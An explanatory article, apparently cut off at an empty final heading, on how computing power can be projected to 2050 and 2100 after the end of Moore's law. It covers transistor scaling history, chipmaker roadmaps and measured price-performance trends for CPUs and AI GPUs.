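# Projecting computing power to 2050 and 2100 after the end of Moore's law: what trends can and cannot support

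## What is being projected, and what the end of Moore's law means

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the microscopic switches that make up processors and memory. From the early 1970s until about 2005, packing more of them onto a chip also made computers faster and cheaper at a fairly steady rate, and forecasters got used to extending that trend to estimate how much computing power the world would have in several decades. Many forecasts of artificial intelligence still rely on such extrapolations, which now run to 2050 or even 2100.

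A trend line for computing power can represent the number of transistors on a chip, the speed of a processor, the speed that a dollar buys, or the amount of computing used to train one AI system. These have grown at different rates and for different reasons, and they need not slow down together. How well programmers use computing power and what AI systems can do with it are separate questions.

### Units

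A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. The number of FLOP measures how much computation is done, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a machine's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a processor rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

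That rating holds for 16-bit numbers. Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits, so more operations fit on the same area of silicon. Slides by Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, put the company's H100 chip at about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. One chip may therefore be rated twice as fast as another only because its rating uses numbers half as long. Del Sozzo and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* by fitting a separate trend to each precision. Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles statistics on AI, instead multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so halving the bits and doubling the operations leaves the score unchanged.

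Price-performance is computing speed per inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware, measured in FLOP/s per dollar. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) tracks it for GPUs, the highly parallel chips on which developers train most AI models. Price-performance depends partly on commercial terms. In Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e offers almost six times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's H100, but Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and NVIDIA's at what outside customers pay, including NVIDIA's profit margin. The speeds are also the peaks listed on specification sheets, which real workloads seldom reach.

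Energy efficiency is the number of operations per joule, which equals FLOP/s per watt. An H100 draws 700 watts, so running at full speed with 16-bit numbers, it performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule.

Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one AI model. Definitions differ somewhat on what to include. Heim and Koessler would count only the large initial training run, while a recital of the EU's AI Act also includes the later stages that improve a model before release.

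### From dollars to effective compute

Two multiplications connect a budget to what it buys:

training compute = spending on the run × FLOP bought per dollar

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how little training compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method needs a quarter of the compute for the same result, each FLOP achieves as much as four did with the old method. Effective compute accounts for this by giving the number of FLOP that would be needed with the methods of a reference year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the path from spending to performance with two functions, one that converts dollars into operations and another that converts operations into performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93%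 accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because of both cheaper chips and better methods.

For example, suppose a chip costs $30,000, has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and runs for three years (about 10^8 seconds) at an average of a third of its peak. It performs roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 10^18 FLOP per dollar of hardware. Including electricity, buildings and networking would lower that figure. At this rate, a developer who spends $100 million on one run gets 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms have become four times as efficient since the reference year, effective compute is 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

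Suppose that over the next ten years the budget grows tenfold, price-performance doubles every 2.5 years (a factor of 16), and algorithms improve by another factor of ten. Training compute then rises 160-fold to 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP. Effective compute rises 1,600-fold to 6.4 × 10^29, with better chips contributing only a factor of 16.

Growth rates multiply in the same way, so any third rate can be calculated from the other two. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) assumes that training compute grows fivefold a year and hardware improves 1.4-fold, and divides to get spending growth of 3.57-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates all three rates separately, and they are roughly consistent. Training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold, which multiply to 5.2-fold, close to the estimated 5-fold growth in training compute. On these figures, about three-quarters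 of the recent growth in training compute, counted in doublings, came from bigger budgets, so it should not be mistaken for Moore's law.

The identity is an accounting definition, and it hides a difference in timing. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, a software improvement raises the output of every chip already in service, whereas a hardware improvement helps only on chips not yet bought. A more serious difficulty is that effective compute can be defined only relative to a chosen measure of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute for the largest experiments rose 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018, the product of a 300,000-fold rise in raw compute and a 25-fold gain in efficiency. They called the result "somewhat defensible" on a narrow definition of the capabilities in question.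 Heim and Koessler found no agreement on which performance measure to use and advised regulators against relying on effective compute for now.

### What Moore claimed

Moore's law began as a narrower claim than most versions now in circulation. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then director of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, started from cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of silicon and packaging over more of them, but past a certain point so many chips are defective that the cost per component rises again. At any time, therefore, there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, wrote that it had grown by "roughly a factor of two per year", and saw no reason why the rate should not stay nearly constant for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components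 by 1975. He counted resistors and diodes as well as transistors, and he gave no rate for increases in speed. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his trend line through five points.

A decade later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that chip complexity had roughly doubled every year and broke the 65,000-fold increase since 1959 into its sources. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "device and circuit cleverness", mostly using up the idle space between components. He expected chips to keep getting larger and lines finer, but thought cleverness could add perhaps only a further factor of four. He concluded that the pace would slow by about 1980, and that the new slope "might approximate a doubling every two years".

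Moore's 1975 method is more useful to a modern forecaster than the number it produced. He separated the growth in chip complexity into its sources, considered how much further each could improve, and lowered his projected growth rate because one was nearing its limit.

In IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (2015), Chris Mack, a specialist in the printing of chips, traced how the law's meaning later shifted from more components on each chip to smaller and cheaper transistors. In popular use it came to mean a doubling of computing power. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls that reading wrong, since extra transistors can go into memory or additional cores and need not make a given program faster. The error did little harm while Dennard scaling held. Under that rule, smaller transistors used proportionally less power, so engineers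 could run each new generation faster without overheating it. The rule failed in the early 2000s, and processor speed stopped rising in step with the number of transistors.

### Density, cost and computing per dollar

In its literal sense, "the end of Moore's law" means that transistor density stops doubling on schedule because manufacturers can no longer shrink the features on a chip as fast as they used to.

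The end of Moore's law can also mean that the cost per transistor stops falling. That may happen while density is still rising, because a denser process costs more per square centimetre of silicon. According to Mack's figures in IEEE Spectrum, in the decade before 2015 the cost of finished silicon rose about 10% a year while the area per transistor shrank about 25%, so each transistor still got about 17% cheaper annually. The saving disappears if the cost of silicon rises fast enough or the shrinking slows enough, and some people in the industry think it already has. Zvi Or-Bach, who has a stake in the question because his company promotes a rival way of building chips, cites a 2023 presentation by Google's Milind Shah, according to which cost per transistor has been flat since the 28 nm generation. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* dates that generation to 2012.

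Finally, it can mean that computing per dollar stops improving. This is the sense that matters for AI projections, and it does not follow from either of the others. NVIDIA's conference talk *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) shows why. The speed of a single NVIDIA chip at running AI models rose about 1,000-fold in the ten years or so after 2012. The talk credits about 16-fold of this to shorter number formats and 12.5-fold to complex instructions, which each do many arithmetic steps and so have less overhead from fetching and decoding. The change in manufacturing process from 28 nm to 5 nm gave about 2.5-fold. Most of the remaining factor of two came from sparsity, a technique for skipping multiplications by zero.

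These are a vendor's figures for speed per chip, and they don't account for price. But chip prices rose much more slowly than speed. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's recent GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after adjusting for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or about 37 times the performance per dollar.

Computing per dollar can even improve because chip design stagnates. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, which sketched a 144-fold improvement over about twenty years: a factor of 3 from better transistors, 6 from chip designs suited to AI, and 8 from economics. When designs stop changing every couple of years, makers can spread development costs over longer production runs, cut prices and optimise the designs they have.

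Almost all of these gains can happen only once, though. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers took three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number is a single bit. A maker that has paid off its research costs cannot pay them off again. So computing per dollar can keep growing after transistor scaling ends, quite possibly for a decade or two, but nothing in this list would keep it growing until 2100.

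### Doubling times over long horizons

A quantity that grows by a constant percentage each year doubles in a constant time. If the doubling time is T years, after t years the quantity has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T). Ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand, and twenty multiply it by about a million.

Growth like this soon runs off an ordinary chart, so people plot it on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, often ten (one order of magnitude). Exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope shows the growth rate. Moore's 1965 chart used this kind of scale. It can mislead, because two lines with slightly different slopes look much the same over ten years of data but give very different values when extended far enough.

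The table applies the formula to three doubling times for price-performance. Epoch AI measured 1.7 years for AI chips sold since 2023 and about 2.5 years in an earlier dataset of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The 4.1-year row represents a much slower pace.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Factor by 2050 (24 years) | Factor by 2100 (74 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 50% | about 18,000 | about 1.3 × 10^13 |
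| 2.5 years | 32% | about 780 | about 8 × 10^8 |
| 4.1 years | 18% | about 58 | about 2.7 × 10^5 |

The fastest row is about 300 times the slowest by 2050 and nearly 50 million times the slowest by 2100. Even a single dataset can give a wide spread. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for its recent trend runs from 36% to 66% growth a year, and over 24 years those rates give factors of about 1,600 and 190,000. This interval covers only the uncertainty from fitting a line to twelve quarters of sales, not the uncertainty about whether the growth rate will hold. Within those twelve quarters, growth was 6% a year until the middle of 2024 and then close to 100% a year, as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

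### Projections and forecasts

People project computing power for different purposes. Cotra wanted to know when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. *GATE* uses a path of effective compute as an input to a model of investment and automation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines how slower growth in compute would affect the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Regulators want to know which developers their rules will cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper computing lets more developers reach that threshold.

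A projection continues a stated trend under stated assumptions, while a forecast is what its author expects to happen and can turn out wrong. The table above is a projection, so its arithmetic stays correct whatever happens to the chip industry. The two can differ greatly by 2100. Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years, and continuing that rate from 2020 to 2100 would multiply it about four billion times. But she expected growth to level off, and her forecast stops at a factor of one million. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she regarded this forecast as probably the least informed piece of her model.

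## The transistor record and the industry's roadmaps

In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out Dennard scaling, a method that kept faster chips from overheating for about thirty years.

### How Dennard scaling worked

The voltage on a transistor's gate determines whether current can flow through a channel next to it. Dennard's recipe was to divide every length and voltage by the same factor, k. The electric field inside the transistor is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and the smaller device behaves like the larger one. The table shows the results when k is 1.4, roughly one generation of shrinking.

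| Quantity | Changes by | With k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, thickness of insulation | 1/k | 0.7 |
| Area per transistor | 1/k² | 0.5 |
| Voltage | 1/k | 0.7 |
| Current | 1/k | 0.7 |
| Switching time | 1/k | 0.7 |
| Power per transistor (voltage × current) | 1/k² | 0.5 |
| Power per unit of chip area | 1 | 1 |

A chip of the same size therefore held twice as many transistors, ran about 40% faster and needed no more power.

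The weak point was voltage, which fell from 5 volts but got stuck near 1 volt. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. At room temperature, each 60 millivolts by which the gate stays below its switching threshold cuts this leakage tenfold at best. The limit comes from the thermal energy of electrons, so shrinking the transistor does not improve it. Every 60 millivolts that designers took off the threshold therefore multiplied leakage by about ten. Lowering only the supply voltage would have made transistors slower, because the gap between supply and threshold voltage drives the current that makes them fast. The insulation under the gate had also become only a few atoms thick, and electrons tunnelled through it.

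The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. If V cannot fall, shrinking the transistor's dimensions by a factor of 1.4 reduces only C. If the clock frequency then rises by the same factor, each transistor uses as much power as before but takes up half the area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. If the clock frequency stays constant, the heat per square millimetre still rises by 40%.

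Designers raised clock speeds from about 5 MHz in IBM's 1981 personal computer to 2 GHz in 2000, but speeds levelled off in 2004, according to the magazine Asterisk. Designers then used the additional transistors for more processor cores, which help only when a program can do many things at once. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make the program more than ten times faster. The yearly gain in the speed of a single sequence of instructions fell from about 50% in the late 1990s to about 5%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036*. Neural networks avoided most of this slowdown because training them consists largely of matrix multiplications, which split easily across thousands of small arithmetic units. Chips specialised for that work could keep getting faster as designers added transistors.

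### Node names and real dimensions

Chipmakers call each generation of manufacturing process a node and name it after a length, such as 28 nm or 2 nm. The length once matched a feature on the chip, but the name is now a marketing label. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) gives the real dimensions from a roadmap by imec, a Belgian research institute where rival chipmakers and toolmakers develop technology together. On a 2 nm chip, neighbouring gates are 48 nm apart and neighbouring wires 22 nm apart, centre to centre.

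Process names are a poor way to compare different companies' chips, too. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (2026) gives a gate spacing of 50 nm for Intel's 18A process, whose name suggests 1.8 nm, and 45 nm for the older N3 process from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips for other firms.

A better measure of logic density is the footprint of a standard cell, the small block from which designers build logic circuits. The basic unit of that footprint is gate spacing multiplied by cell height, which at imec's 2 nm node is 48 nm × 132 nm, or 6,336 square nanometres.

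### Density, memory cells and cost

NVIDIA's data-centre chips provide a convenient record of transistor density. The company publishes transistor counts and makes each die (a single piece of silicon) close to the largest size one lithographic exposure can cover, a little over 800 mm², so the number of transistors per die roughly tracks density.

| Chip | Year | TSMC process | Transistors per die | Gain |
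|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 21 billion | |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 54 billion | 2.6× |
| H100 | 2022 | 5 nm family | 80 billion | 1.5× |
| Blackwell | 2024 | 5 nm family, refined | 104 billion | 1.3× |
| Rubin | 2026 | 3 nm | 168 billion | 1.6× |

The total gain is eightfold in nine years, a doubling about every three years. Doubling every two years would have given a 23-fold gain. NVIDIA advertises 208 billion transistors for Blackwell and 336 billion for Rubin, but each product joins two dies, and buyers pay for both.

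These averages hide a large difference between logic and memory. Processors keep data they need immediately in SRAM, a fast memory built on the chip, usually with six transistors per bit. SRAM cells have nearly stopped shrinking. Schilling (2026), in *N2X tritt in den Hintergrund*, reports that TSMC's SRAM density rose 6% from the 5 nm generation to N3E, a version of its 3 nm process, and 11% from there to 2 nm. TSMC promises a further 28% for A14, its next full generation, due in 2028. If it delivers, SRAM density will have risen by half in the eight years since 5 nm production began in 2020. SRAM is hard to shrink because the six transistors must match closely to hold a bit reliably, and random differences between transistors grow as they get smaller. SRAM also gains little from the wiring changes that make logic cells more compact. A chip that needs more SRAM must therefore give it more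 area or stack it on a separate die.

Transistor density rose about 50% from the A100 to the H100, so with equal yields the transistors got cheaper only if the price of a finished wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips, rose by less than 50%. Foundries do not publish their prices, and estimates of cost per transistor conflict. Chris Mack's figures, which end in 2015, show it still falling, while Milind Shah's show it flat since the 28 nm generation. Asterisk, relying on the consultancy International Business Strategies, reports that it reached its low at 28 nm in 2011 and then rose to levels last seen around 2005. The estimates disagree about the years around 2012, but it matters more for a projection that neither of the two covering recent generations shows the old decline continuing.

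Current prices fit this pattern. *TSMC Plans To Raise Semiconductor Prices By 10% In 2027* (Sohail, 2026) reports that the increase will apply to old processes as well as new ones, and ITHome's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026) mentions expectations of up to 20%. A 10% rise would cancel the entire density gain of A16, TSMC's next process for AI chips, which is 7% to 10% denser than the one before it. Some of the increase may reflect a seller's market and could reverse, but the cost of equipment is harder to bring down.

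Lithography is the clearest case. Chipmakers print circuits by projecting light through a patterned mask, and the smallest feature they can print in one exposure is roughly

0.32 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

where the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. Today's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm and an aperture of 0.33, which gives 13 nm. The newer "High-NA" machines have an aperture of 0.55 and reach 8 nm. In 2022 Tom's Hardware put the price of the first one at $400 million. Chipmakers can print finer patterns with the older machines by exposing a layer more than once, but each additional exposure takes time and adds defects. A chart by ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, put the limit of the present machines at about 500 million transistors per square millimetre, and that of High-NA at about 1,000 million or somewhat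 more. The H100 has 98 million.

### What the current roadmaps promise

TSMC's public plan runs to 2029. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that A14 will have 23% higher logic density than the 2 nm process, with 10% to 15% more speed or 25% to 30% less power. The A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre. On a typical mix of logic, SRAM and analogue circuits, the density gain is 20%. A13 follows in 2029, and TSMC (2026) promises only a 6% saving in area from it. Together, the two processes would raise logic density by about 30% in the four years after the 2 nm process entered volume production in late 2025. At that rate, density would take about ten years to double.

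Energy efficiency is improving faster than density. According to ITHome, TSMC expects A12, its 2029 process for AI chips, to be 2.3 times as energy-efficient as N3P, a 3 nm process that entered production in 2025. For a chip limited by heat, gains in efficiency matter more than gains in density.

Intel's dated plans end a year earlier. It intends to start trial production of its 14A process in the second half of 2027 and volume production in 2028, according to *Intel just pulled its 14A production schedule forward by a year* (Digital Trends, 2026). Only months before, *Intel says 14A is on track for 2028 risk production* (Kundu, 2026) gave those dates as 2028 and 2029. Intel says it has begun work on 10A and 7A but gives no dates for them.

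imec looks much further ahead. The table takes the dimensions that Tom's Hardware reports from its 2026 roadmap and multiplies them to get the cell footprint.

| Node | Year | Gate spacing | Cell height | Footprint | Density gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6,336 nm² | |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5,175 nm² | 1.22× |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 4,116 nm² | 1.26× |
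| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 3,360 nm² | 1.23× |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2,688 nm² | 1.25× |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1,950 nm² | 1.38× |

Over twelve years the footprint shrinks by a factor of 3.2, so density doubles about every seven years. If the node names were literal dimensions, going from 2 nm to 0.3 nm would shrink the area by a factor of 44. From 2026 to 2050, logic density would grow about 11-fold at imec's rate and about 5-fold at TSMC's. Doubling every two years would give a factor of 4,096. Even if everything in imec's plan works, it is incompatible with any projection to 2050 that relies on transistor density growing at the historical pace.

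Gate spacing barely changes after 2030, so almost all of the gain comes from making cells shorter. Four changes to the transistor and its wiring are supposed to achieve this:

- **Gate-all-around transistors** are already in production at 2 nm. In the previous design, the FinFET, the gate touches the channel on three sides. Here the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets and the gate surrounds each of them, which reduces leakage. imec expects to extend this design to A10 by placing an insulating wall between neighbouring transistors so that they can sit closer together.
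- **Backside power delivery** moves the power wiring underneath the transistors. At present, power may have to pass through 15 or more layers of metal from above, competing with signal wires for space. TSMC introduces the change with A16 and credits the process with 8% to 10% more speed or 15% to 20% less power.
- **Stacked transistors**, or CFETs, put the two complementary types of transistor that logic needs on top of each other instead of side by side. Always Be Curious cites Intel experiments in which this made logic circuits 30% to 50% smaller. In imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs*, the institute plans to introduce them at A7, and in imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* it expects them to carry the roadmap to at least A3.
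- **Two-dimensional materials** would replace silicon in the channel. Very thin silicon conducts poorly. imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* describes crystals whose single layers are about 0.7 nm thick and should still conduct well. They belong to A2, which imec's May 2026 roadmap places around 2041.

Stacking gives a one-time gain unless engineers can keep adding layers, and heat makes that difficult. Two active layers produce up to twice the heat under the same cooled surface, and imec expects local hot spots to get worse.

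Chipmakers can also put more silicon in one package. TSMC currently makes packages with an area of 5.5 full-size lithography exposures. It plans packages of 14 exposures for 2028, enough for about ten large processor dies, and of 40 exposures for 2029. Larger packages raise the number of transistors per product far faster than increases in density do, and for some AI workloads they also save time and energy in moving data. But each additional die costs about as much as the last, so larger packages do little to lower the cost per transistor.

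### How earlier roadmaps and predictions turned out

imec has published similar roadmaps for years, which makes it possible to check how its dates have moved. In February 2023 imec promised A2 by 2036, with a new node every two to two and a half years. PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap* reports 2039 from the 2025 edition. The May 2026 edition has about 2041, and another 2026 version, described by Wccftech, has 2043. In a little over three years, A2 went from 13 years away to at least 15. The end of wire shrinking has moved even further. An earlier roadmap covered in eeNews Europe's *IMEC semiconductor roadmap shows end of metal-pitch scaling* had wire spacing reach its final 12 to 16 nm in 2030, and the May 2026 edition reaches the same figure in 2038.

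Forecasts for nearer dates were more accurate. In 2022 imec expected gate-all-around transistors at the 2 nm node in 2024, and TSMC started volume production of them in late 2025. Imec also expected stacked transistors around 2032 and now expects them in 2033. Its forecast for high-NA lithography was less accurate, at least for TSMC. In 2023 imec expected the technology to enter volume production in 2025 or 2026, but TSMC plans to do without it through 2029. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, called the machines "very, very expensive" and praised his engineers for getting more out of the old ones. A roadmap can therefore predict density correctly even if manufacturers reach it by a different method.

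Company plans can also be wrong about the next few years. Intel scheduled a process called 20A for 2024 and then cancelled it. *Moore's Law* (Holt, 2016), by Intel's head of manufacturing, argued that the law had a path forward, but the company's next process, 10 nm, reached volume production only in 2019, about three years late. Chipmakers publish roadmaps partly to win customers and investors, and imec depends on the industry for its research partnerships, so they all have little to gain by announcing that progress will stop.

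People who predicted the end of Moore's law have a poor record too. In 2013 Robert Colwell, a former chief architect at Intel who was then at DARPA, the US defence research agency, picked 2020 as the earliest date for the end, allowed that it might be 2022, and expected it to come at 7 nm or 5 nm. TSMC has since put 3 nm and 2 nm processes into production. The industry's own International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors was similarly early. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) reports the roadmap's conclusion that shrinking would stop being economic by 2021 and that manufacturers would probably turn to stacking. The roadmap's successor, the IRDS, projected that shrinking would last until about 2028, and according to Asterisk its chair, Paolo Gargini, put the limit of lithography at around 2029.

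Progress has not stopped, but it is falling short of the optimists' predictions. In 2020 imec wrote that density would roughly follow Moore's law for another eight to ten years. Doubling every two years would multiply density by 2.8 between late 2025 and 2028, but TSMC promises only 1.23. Colwell was wrong that the end would come at 5 nm, but the two-year doubling did break down in roughly the years he named. The 2015 roadmap was right about the direction of change, though not the date. imec expects gate spacing to stop shrinking in 2030 and stacking to take over. Forecasters expected a sudden stop, but progress has slowed over a long period, so a single end date describes it badly.

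The best argument against reading much into that slowdown is that engineers have escaped apparent dead ends before, as An Steegen, then at imec, argued in 2017. She conceded that the "happy scaling era", in which each node doubled the number of transistors for the same cost, had ended 10 to 12 years earlier, but said the industry had always found a way out of such periods. Much evidence supports her view. FinFETs reduced leakage when flat transistors could not, EUV replaced lithography that had run out of resolution, and gate-all-around transistors came when fins stopped improving. Nobody in 1995 could have predicted when all of these would arrive, so a roadmap that ends in 2041 may only reflect how far ahead researchers can see.

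This history gives reason to expect some further progress after the charts end, but not at any particular rate. The later inventions kept density rising, but they did not restore the earlier pace or fall in cost, and each required more expensive equipment. Clock speed is the clearest warning against assuming that a trend will continue. It rose about 400-fold between 1981 and 2000, and engineers had strong commercial reasons to keep raising it, but more than twenty years of work has not restarted the trend.

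## Measured trends in computing per dollar and per watt

Computing per dollar has kept improving faster than transistor density. Economists have traced it back to hand calculation, and several groups have measured it for the GPUs that run AI. The doubling times in these studies range from about one year to more than twenty years, mostly because the studies differ in what they count as computing and in whose prices they use.

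### The long record

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to personal computers. Because no single test suits them all, he compared the early machines by addition speed, computers built between the Second World War and about 1975 by a formula that included memory and word size, and later ones by benchmark programs. He linked the results on a scale where 1 is the speed of manual calculation, defined as adding two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplying them in 80. To get a cost per calculation, he assumed a 10% real interest rate, 10% depreciation a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, and included estimates of operating costs.

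By 2006, an inflation-adjusted dollar bought about 7 trillion times as much computing as in 1850. Nearly all of that gain came after about 1944, when Nordhaus found a break in the trend. The table gives his later growth rates as doubling times.

| Period | Doubling time of computing per dollar |
|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
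| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

Nordhaus could not explain the slow growth from 1975 to 1985. A forecaster who extended that rate for another ten years would have predicted about a ninefold gain, but the actual gain was about 1,700-fold.

AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares an earlier version of Nordhaus's work with three other long datasets. Since the 1940s, instructions per second per dollar have grown tenfold about every five years (doubling every 1.5 years), and FLOP/s per dollar tenfold about every 7.7 years (doubling every 2.3 years). Two of the three datasets behind the first figure take much of their data from the same source, the roboticist Hans Moravec, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. AI Impacts also found that the cheapest 32-bit computing improved more slowly from about 2011 to 2017, growing tenfold every 10 to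 16 years, or doubling every three to five years.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the record for CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, to 2022. They matched chip prices to scores on SPEC, an industry benchmark made up of real applications, and allowed the trend to change in 2005 and 2015. Averaged over four versions of the benchmark, computing per dollar doubled every 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005, every 3.4 years in the next decade and every 21 years after 2015. The last figure depends heavily on the benchmark for single floating-point tasks, on which the cost of computing rose by about 15% a year. Leaving it out gives a doubling time of about eight years, which is still a severe slowdown. This time, a forecaster who extended the 2000–2005 trend would have overestimated progress, predicting a gain of about 90-fold from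 2005 to 2015 when the actual gain was about eightfold.

Whether computing in general slowed this much depends on how much of it had moved to GPUs. Nobody has good data on that, so Coyle and Hampton tried different assumptions. If GPUs did 1% of computing in 2006, computing per dollar doubled about every 16 years after 2015 if their share grew by 10% a year, and every 3.6 years if it grew by 30% a year.

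### The record for GPUs

In 2022, Epoch AI combined two existing datasets into a list of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Price-performance for 32-bit arithmetic doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. The GPUs with the best price-performance in each month improved more slowly, doubling every 2.95 years. The 26 GPUs that AI researchers commonly used improved faster, doubling every 2.07 years, but Epoch AI suspected that this was because laboratories had started buying better chips. It concluded that a doubling time below two years or above three was implausible.

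Coyle and Hampton fitted the same 470 GPUs with a break in 2015 and found a change that a single trend line does not show. The doubling time was 2.1 years before the break and 3.7 years after it. By this measure, GPU progress slowed just as AI developers began buying GPUs in large numbers.

The measure leaves out specialized circuits that chip designers were adding at the time. In 2017, NVIDIA began adding tensor cores, circuits that only multiply and add small blocks of numbers. The first version multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices of 16-bit numbers and added a third, completing 64 multiply-and-add steps in one clock cycle. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), tensor cores working with 16-bit numbers were on average about 8 times as fast as the same chip's ordinary 32-bit units, and about 15 times as fast on the H100. Ordinary 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years,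 so an eightfold gain equals about seven years of progress at that rate.

In a 2026 study, Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each property. Peak speed doubled every 1.43 years at 16-bit precision and every 1.67 years at 32-bit precision. At 64-bit precision, which many scientific simulations use, it doubled every 2.05 years on chips with many 64-bit units and every 3.79 years on the rest.

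Launch prices and rated power also rose, by 14.8% and 4.6% a year (22.7% and 8.6% for the fastest GPU of each year). Speed per dollar therefore grew by 40.8% a year at 16 bits and 31.3% at 32 bits. Dividing the growth in speed by the growth in power gives an annual increase in speed per watt of 55% at 16 bits and 45% at 32 bits, or doubling times of 1.6 and 1.9 years. The figures per dollar are less certain than those per watt because Del Sozzo and colleagues found launch prices for only 68 of the 102 GPUs.

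The growth rate of 49% a year comes from Epoch AI's 2026 study, which measures the average performance per dollar of the chips customers bought. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the study multiplies the performance of each of 24 chips from six companies by the number sold, adds the results, and divides the total by what buyers spent. Most chips keep a single price throughout, so the average changes mainly when spending shifts from one chip to another. It jumped after mid-2024 because spending shifted to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, which went from 20% of spending at the end of 2024 to 79% a year later.

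| Study | Hardware | Measure of speed | Doubling time per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, 2015–2022 | Benchmark programs | 21 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs after 2015 | 32-bit peak | 3.7 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit peak | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | AI chips, 2010–2023 | 32-bit peak | 2.1 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit peak with tensor cores | 2.5 years |
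| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Same | 16-bit peak with tensor cores | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips by sales, 2023–2025 | Operations × bits | 1.7 years |

### Why the rates differ

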